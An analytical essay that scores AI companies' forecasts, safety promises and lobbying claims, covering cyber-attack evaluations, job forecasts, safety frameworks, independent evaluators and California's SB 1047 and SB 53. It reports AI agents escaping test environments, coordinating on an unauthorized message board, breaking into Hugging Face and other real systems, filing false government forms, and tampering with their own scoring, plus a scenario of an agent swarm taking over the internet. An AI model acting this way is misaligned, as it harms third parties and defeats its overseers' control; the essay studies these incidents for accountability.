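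The model's capability was real but modest, and little harm followed. OpenAI can't take much credit for that, because two recent Brown University graduates had published a copy of about the same size in August, which anyone could use. OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible, so the episode is better evidence that its warning was premature than that it was dishonest. Machine-written spam did become a serious nuisance a few years later, with much better models.

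In April 2026 Anthropic also held back a model, this time with stronger evidence. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed a head start. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tried it on a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The capability Anthropic described was real, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the attack within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

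OpenAI then made a bolder and more clearly defined claim. Its safety framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by September 2 the company had decided Astra had reached it.

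The evidence that Astra can break many real systems is mixed. The security company Irregular asked the model to attack real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones. Its predecessor succeeded on 14 to 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges that Irregular labels "Elite."

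The evidence for attacking a protected target from a broad goal is stronger. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has better defenses than the earlier network, and the designers left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

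| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. However, AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test also used only one simulated network, while the other way to meet the definition requires success against "many" real systems.

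Even so, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had already revised its estimate of how quickly the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling, from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from about threefold to almost sixfold. Independent experts thus expected too much of AI in the biology laboratory and too little in hacking, which is a good reason to score the two subjects separately.

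The public can't use Astra the way AISI did. OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can use a different model. In a comparison published last summer, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, anyone could run a model close to GPT-6 Astra in hacking ability by the spring of 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

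The harm so far is smaller than the test results might suggest. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform hacking within months, not years. By late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still hadn't seen one when they published their annual report on November 3 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

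Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that basic security would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. The attackers mostly used freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The rise had apparently begun before officials noticed it, so a scorer should wait a few months before marking any cyber warning as a false alarm.

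Another measure is the share of known software flaws that attackers exploit. More than 100,000 flaws had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and finds that the share exploited has stayed near 1.4 percent. Even with a steady share, attackers exploit twice as many flaws when the total doubles. For example, 1.4 percent of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400. Twice as many exploited flaws doesn't necessarily mean twice as many attacks, since a criminal can do a lot of damage with one old flaw.

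The companies' claims about cyber capability have therefore held up well. Their claims about harm are harder to assess, partly because defenders used the same models to fix flaws, as Anthropic had intended.

### Entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The one-year mark passed in May 2026 without job losses or unemployment on that scale. US unemployment was between 4 and 5 percent early in the year. Employment is unlikely to have collapsed since then, because the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, by the government's revised estimate.

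If employers were replacing office workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Workers' share of income fits the warning better. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of national income that quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This would happen if companies replaced staff with software, but also if chipmakers and data center owners earned enormous profits while employment stayed the same.

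None of these numbers isolates young office workers, whose employment might be falling while the averages look healthy. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused, since interest rates rose and technology companies cut back over the same period. Yale University's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole in October 2025. Even if AI caused the entire decline, 13 percent in the most exposed occupations is far smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

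The forecast runs until May 2030, and it will be hard to judge even then. Amodei said "could," so no outcome would strictly prove him wrong. He also didn't say which jobs are entry-level, or whether a job that an employer never advertises counts as eliminated. The losses might consist mainly of graduates who can't find a first job, whom layoff figures would miss. A fair test would fix the list of occupations and the age group now, and compare employment in 2030 with what population growth alone would predict.

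The unemployment figure is much easier to check. It is also the more extreme claim, because people who lose office jobs often find other work. Amodei could therefore be right about entry-level jobs but badly wrong about unemployment.

### Reassurances

People who dismiss catastrophic risk have an advantage that has little to do with their judgment, which is that catastrophes are rare even on most pessimists' estimates. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent a year, and an optimist puts it at 0.1 percent. The probability of three quiet years is:

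if the pessimist is right: 0.9³ ≈ 0.73

if the optimist is right: 0.999³ ≈ 0.997

A listener who started out undecided between the optimist and the pessimist should now give the pessimist about a 42 percent chance of being right, down from 50. Humanity's survival since 2023 therefore favors the optimists only slightly. Checking the reasons they gave is more informative.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, because a machine isn't alive and doesn't want anything. His conclusion can't be disproved while humanity survives, but a later incident weakens his reason for it. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Whether or not they "wanted" to in Andreessen's sense, a system can evidently pursue harmful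 aims without being alive.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked basic abilities such as planning and reasoning, and were less intelligent than a cat. Models that spend fifteen hours working their way into a protected network clearly have some ability to plan, so that argument no longer holds, though LeCun may still be right that they won't threaten humanity.

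Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed a more testable standard in July 2024. *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* argued that the starting point for judging a model's harm should be whether it adds to what people can quickly find on Google, which is almost exactly what the biology studies measured. By this standard, the models of 2025 added a great deal on written tasks but little in the laboratory. Zuckerberg's reassurance therefore held up for practical work. His premise that the models only learn what is already online was not very comforting, however, because novices with full internet access still did about four times better on written tasks when they also had AI.

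In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but the top models were close together. They have remained close, and GPT-5.5 quickly matched Mythos Preview. But his dismissal of the self-improvement prediction looks premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he isn't neutral, but Sacks had treated the question as settled after a single disappointing summer.

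Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has mostly disputed the warnings about jobs. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, including the forecast about entry-level work. The evidence so far favors Huang, but the forecast runs until May 2030. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that "doomer" stories were hurting the industry and society. That may be true, but it concerns the effect of the warnings and can't be scored as a claim about the risk.

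The optimists' conclusions have thus held up better than their reasons. With Amodei's biology warning, the reason (models would acquire expert knowledge) has held up better than the conclusion (many more people could carry out an attack). How accurate each side seems therefore depends on whether the scorer checks its conclusions or its reasons.

### Warnings still pending

Several warnings can be checked over the next few years. This section includes the NCSC's because its officials have no product to sell, although they do have an interest in protecting their agency's budget.

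| Source and date | Warning | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents "could be capable of" taking over the internet | March to September 2027 |
| NCSC, November 2026 | AI-powered malware "highly likely" in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure | 2028 |
| NCSC, November 2026 | China and Russia will routinely use AI in cyber operations | 2028 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2030 |

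The ransomware warning is the easiest to score. In British government assessments, "highly likely" normally means 80 to 90 percent, so the forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01 to 0.04 if the attack happens and 0.64 to 0.81 if it doesn't. However, the headline of the agency's press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, describes the UK as "facing" such attacks "within two years" and gives no probability. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year.

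Amodei writes that in the July break-in, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For comparison, the White House estimated that NotPetya, often called the costliest cyberattack in history, caused about $10 billion in damage.

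He is therefore forecasting what a swarm could do, not predicting that one will do it, so he won't have been wrong if September 2027 passes without it happening. The capability is moving in the direction he feared. GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months after his essay, broke into AISI's network in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. But there is a large gap between one company's network and the entire internet, which millions of people defend.

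Nobody would be asking the agents in Amodei's scenario to attack, so the score for use has to measure whether they would attack unprompted. In September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. So the misalignment in his scenario persists, at least in that model.

The essay also asks AI companies to slow down to prevent this. If they do, and no much stronger model appears by September 2027, it would be fair to record the prediction as "void." If they keep releasing stronger models at the current pace, outside testers could settle most of the question by releasing a large group of agents into a sealed copy of many different networks, with the safeguards off. The testers would need to agree beforehand on how many machines the agents must control, and for how long, to count as taking over.

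## Checking claims that safeguards are ready

A company's claim that its safeguards are ready is often harder to check than a forecast, even though it describes something the company controls, because the company also controls the evidence. A definite promise, such as "we will publish a safety report with every major model," is the best thing to look for because anyone can check whether the company kept it. A statement like "we take safety seriously" is too vague to check.

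As with a forecast, the scorer records the promise's wording and deadline, then looks for anything the company published to show it kept the promise. The scorer also has to check whether the company changed the promise before the deadline. People tend to skip this check, but without it a company could keep a perfect record by rewriting each promise shortly before it came due. Archived copies of the company's web pages are often the only way to detect such a change.

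### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies against the commitments.

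The wording was too loose to score directly, so the researchers split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

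OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta scored 67 percent, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13, and the average was 53. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could use the weights to run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives the average score for it as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only 17 percent fits the company scores it describes.

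A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its commitment, which doesn't prove the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to reveal how it protects its model weights. Several of the eleven companies also train few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that undercut it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

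The scores are therefore best read as a measure of how well each company documents its safety work. OpenAI's 83 percent means it had published something adequate on 25 of the 30 indicators. Those 25 included advancing AI safety research, even though OpenAI disbanded its best-known safety research team in the year being scored.

### Promises about computing power and model reports

A few promises are specific enough to follow from the announcement to the outcome.

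| Promise | Made | Due | Public proof | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power, as of mid-2023, for aligning superintelligent AI | July 2023 | July 2027 | None | Open, with no sign of delivery |
| Google: a report for each major public release | July 2023 | March 25, 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | A short model card on April 16, 2025 | Late |
| Anthropic: stop scaling up its models if safety measures fall behind | September 2023 | Whenever that happened | — | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
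| Anthropic: let outside evaluators work inside the company | September 2026 | None given | METR's reports of November 2026 | Kept so far |

OpenAI made its promise when it announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it anything close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams.

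OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving alignment much less than a fifth of its total computing power. It promised 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date," spread over four years, and it expected other teams to contribute to the work. If its computing power has since grown tenfold, the promised amount is now only 2 percent of the total. OpenAI may have used that much on alignment without telling anyone, and it could still settle the question by publishing the figure. But a legislator who heard "20 percent" in 2023 probably imagined a fifth of the company's effort, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that alignment ever received close to that.

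Under the White House commitments, Google was to report on every significant new model more powerful than the current frontier. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, and published no safety report with it. Google said the release was experimental and that a report would follow once the model was generally available. The commitment had no exception for experiments, and by the end of March anyone with a Google account could use the model. Google published the model card 22 days after the release, and critics said it lacked detail. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a similar promise it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments.

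The delay caused no known harm. But such a report is meant to let outsiders judge a model before millions of people use it, and one that arrives three weeks later can't do that.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of any large developer, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels of danger and set out the protections each level required. Under the policy, the company would pause if its models advanced faster than its protections.

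In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei contrasted Anthropic's record with its competitors'. "So far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well," he said. He said Anthropic might reach the next danger level that year and would then need protections against misuse and theft of the model.

This was a fair description at the time, since keeping the promise hadn't yet required much. Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 that May. But eight days before the release, it amended the policy so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with unusual access or skill. The narrower standard may have been sensible, because such insiders are very hard to stop. Still, a scorer who read only the final version of the policy would have missed that Anthropic changed the promise just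 before having to keep it.

Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused and careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires regular public reports on risk.

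OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the change won't add much to the overall risk.

The argument about competitors was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors. The pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it became difficult. According to The Next Web, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 cited the withdrawal as one reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers, who numbered more than 1,000 within a week, also objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

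That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This is weaker than the original promise because outsiders can't check what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas they could at least try to check whether a model had reached a danger level without the matching protections.

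To its credit, Anthropic did pause the riskier parts of its training for several weeks that summer, when its framework no longer required it to, though this was far less than a halt to scaling. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some model development over safety concerns. It is fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise than that it broke it, since no outsider has shown that the company passed the point where the old policy required it to stop. Legislators should still give less weight to the next voluntary promise, from Anthropic or anyone else, because of the withdrawal.

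### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this a "significant security incident," according to PBS. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

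OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a contractor's test environment was connected by mistake. GovTech reports that neither Anthropic nor the organizations had noticed at the time.

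Anthropic said that the tests ran without the safeguards it puts on its public models, and that those safeguards would have blocked the behavior, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This is plausible, because the public models have filters that look for hacking as it happens. Anthropic or an outside evaluator could test the claim by repeating the runs in a sealed environment with the filters on.

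But the reassurance covers only products. Both companies had deliberately switched off the safeguards for these tests, so the isolation of the test environment was the only protection. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against any claim that the companies could contain their own experiments, but weak evidence against claims that Claude or ChatGPT is safe for the public to use. Legislators who ask whether "the safeguards" are ready should ask separately about product safeguards and the containment of experiments.

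By the end of August, Anthropic's account had become more self-critical. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described "a failure of operational security" and admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense in these tests. It also said that misalignment in the models played a part.

The same post says that earlier precautions may have prevented worse incidents, a kind of claim that is usually impossible to check. Anthropic had spent about a month that spring repairing its training tasks, because models that learn to cheat in training seem to misbehave more widely. To see what would have happened without the repairs, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable flaws. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as serious.

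This is much better evidence than the absence of disaster. But it probably exaggerates the benefit, because all 80 tasks were flawed, whereas Anthropic had flagged a little over 10 percent of the tasks in its real training mix.

On September 9 Anthropic corrected its count of break-ins from three to four. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes the fourth, from January, which the first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff came across the overlooked records while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as severe. It also judged the models' behavior in these incidents more serious than its system cards had described.

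Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would be a mistake, because a company that reports none may not have searched for any. Anthropic found its four incidents because it looked. Penalizing companies for the incidents they disclose would also give all of them a reason to search less carefully.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot." If internal messages show that its staff had doubts about the test environments before July, the company's earlier assurances about containment will look insincere. If they don't, OpenAI was merely wrong, and the good-faith exemption in SB 53's ban on misleading statements might protect it if the state relies on that law. Either way, the lawsuit could bring out more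 evidence about OpenAI's readiness than the company has reason to disclose voluntarily.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

In October Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents, some on government websites. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model in testing submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them, and an official said its systems were never compromised. In another incident, Philadelphia police received a false tip about a homicide that began, "I may have information regarding this case" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

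Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact "minimal" and the behavior much less severe than the earlier break-ins. That seems right about the harm, but the timing is more troubling for claims that safeguards are ready. The model submitted 19 of the 20 visa applications in August, after Anthropic had disclosed its first incidents and while it was tightening its tests. Its new real-time checks looked for models escaping a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet, so they might not have caught a model filling in an ordinary web form. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

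Officials complained mainly about the timing. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump around the same time and didn't mention them. The company told officials on October 8, then published its report on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi (2026) for *Washington's message to AI execs*. Anthropic replied that it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

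The two accounts conflict only if Amodei already knew of the incidents at the gathering, and neither side has given the exact date of discovery. The delay was between one and about two and a half weeks. SB 53's 15-day limit for critical safety incidents falls within that range, although a batch of false web forms probably wouldn't meet the law's definition. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares. Curi reports that regulators wonder whether Anthropic and OpenAI's habit of releasing bad news on Friday nights is deliberate or due to inexperience. A company that wants the benefit of the doubt could publish the date of discovery with every report.

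The White House responded that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. It named no penalty, so this isn't yet a binding rule, but the statement suggests that officials no longer trusted companies to choose when to report.

### Readiness as an argument against binding rules

The companies said they would follow the White House commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. So, at least on paper, the commitments did not begin as a way to keep legislators away, which critics often suspect is the purpose of the companies' safety promises.

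In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly" outweighed their risks (De, Lima and Zou, 2026, *What is Safety?*). He was asking for regulation at the time, so this reassurance can't count as an argument against it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, he told Congress two years later that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This was a striking change from 2023, when he had recommended licensing, but the reason he gave was competition, which a company can cite whether or not its safeguards work.

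Better examples come from OpenAI's written lobbying. After *TIME* published the company's submissions to the EU in June 2023, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety work but objected to proposals to make that work a legal minimum. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have let a voluntary agreement replace a duty under state law. OpenAI argued that overlapping rules waste effort. That is true when the rules do overlap, but a federal testing agreement that a company can leave at any time is a poor substitute for a law with fines.

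Companies have also cited a lack of readiness when lobbying. In July 2024, Anthropic asked California to weaken the provisions of SB 1047 that would let the state enforce safety measures before any harm occurred, arguing partly that the science was too young for anyone to know which measures to require. This argument is hard to reconcile with a claim that a company's own safeguards are adequate, though a company can consistently believe that it knows how to protect its own models and that a state agency doesn't.

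De and colleagues studied 75 safety documents from three chatbot companies and concluded that the documents present companies as responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. They closely read the documents' language, which can show how companies describe themselves but not what effect the descriptions had on any bill. The pattern also doesn't fit every case. In his November essay, Amodei used Anthropic's voluntary precautions to argue for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, presenting those precautions as a start on the same framework.

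Companies therefore seem to rarely claim explicitly that working safeguards make a law unnecessary. More often, they ask that their existing promises count as compliance. A legislator can then ask what happens if a company withdraws its promises.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but the company can require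 them to remove sensitive details. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

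SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR works from a research center that also hosts staff from AI companies, and METR says some of its people have strong social ties to them. Gyges argues that many of METR's people would fail the independence rules for accountants, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is the strongest, because an AI company can dismiss its evaluators until a law says otherwise, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

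METR's first reports from inside Anthropic, published after Gyges wrote, were less deferential than Gyges's argument would predict. In its August risk report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

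The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but safety frameworks attach consequences to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, since it matched the company's best estimate, but it left out the doubt that mattered most to a reader judging how close the company was to the threshold. An outsider could discover the omission only by seeing both versions.

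The public still has to take METR's word for much of it. METR's accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That concern is real, but it also suits Anthropic, because the same information might embarrass the company or help its competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

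By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The difference may come from the subject, since a study of how a company speeds up its own research touches on its most valuable secrets. If so, outsiders will be least able to check the evidence on the question Amodei says worries him most.

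Access also has effects that don't appear in reports. The January break-in came to light because Anthropic was preparing records for METR. In May, METR reviewed an earlier risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as they had discussed. A company that knows someone will compare its private and public accounts has a reason to write the public one more carefully. Legislators could strengthen that incentive with a simple requirement that companies let evaluators state, for each conclusion, whether the redacted evidence made it look better or worse.

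## Checking claims about what regulation would cost

A claim about the cost of a rule can be scored much like a forecast. The scorer also records who was supposed to pay, because a cost to Google isn't the same as a cost to a start-up or to the state of California, and estimates what companies would have spent without the rule. For example, if a developer already publishes a safety framework, a law that requires one adds only the cost of any extra work needed to meet the law's terms.

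Once the rule has been in effect for a while, the scorer compares the prediction with what happened. If the rule never took effect, the scorer records the prediction as "untestable." The scorer can then use the most similar rule that did take effect as a substitute, but only for the duties the two rules share.

### SB 1047

Most of the predictions about SB 1047 come from letters that its opponents sent in August 2024. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote that the bill "will hinder innovation and investment." NVCA (2024), the venture capital trade association, made a weaker claim, warning of consequences that "could stifle innovation" and harm California's economy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, called the requirements premature and asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

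OpenAI (2024) was more specific, predicting that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many people would leave, how much innovation would slow, or by when, so nobody could have shown the prediction to be false even if Newsom had signed the bill.

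The veto left most of these predictions untestable, but the bill's text is still a partial check on them.

| Prediction | The bill's text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and founders will leave California | Defined developers by what they trained, not where they were based | Untestable, but moving would not have escaped the duties |
| Companies will withhold models from California | Barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk | Untestable |
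| Start-ups will suffer | Set no duties for models that cost $100 million or less to train | Direct harm unlikely, indirect harm untestable |
| Developers will stop releasing open models | Limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but left some liability for versions that others modified | Untestable |
| Developers could go to prison | Early versions required sworn statements, so lying could have been perjury | Wrong about the final bill, which dropped that provision |

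NVCA pointed out that more than 4,200 AI start-ups in California had raised money since 2020, but hardly any of them could have spent $100 million on training one model. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that a state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold from 2027, but that the $100 million minimum would have stayed. The more serious worry was that the bill could hurt start-ups that had no duties under it. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies let anyone download, and Meta and others warned that the bill would make such releases legally risky.

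OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce also argued that the federal government was already dealing with the problem. OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order on AI and the new US AI Safety Institute, and warned that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. President Trump revoked the order five months later, on his first day in office. Neither group could have known who would win the election, but executive orders are easy to revoke, and OpenAI had cited this one as a reason not to pass a law.

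### SB 53 after eleven months

California's SB 53 is the closest stand-in for SB 1047, but it lacks the older bill's shutdown requirement, mandatory audit and ban on unreasonably risky releases, so its effects can't show whether predictions about those provisions were right.

An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, which might have tested one of the predictions of high costs. A later California Assembly committee analysis lists this requirement among the provisions that the legislature dropped to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold. If opponents persuade a legislature to remove the expensive part of a bill, nobody learns whether it would have cost as much as they claimed. A warning about a danger can also go untested if people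 act on it.

OpenAI complained of duplicated work, while the law's supporters expected a light burden. In its findings, according to AGORA's copy of the text, the legislature lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim. It also notes that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, which means much of the cost would have existed without the law.

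The law mostly adds paperwork and deadlines. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models it uses in-house. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. A company that already writes a system card can use it as the required transparency report.

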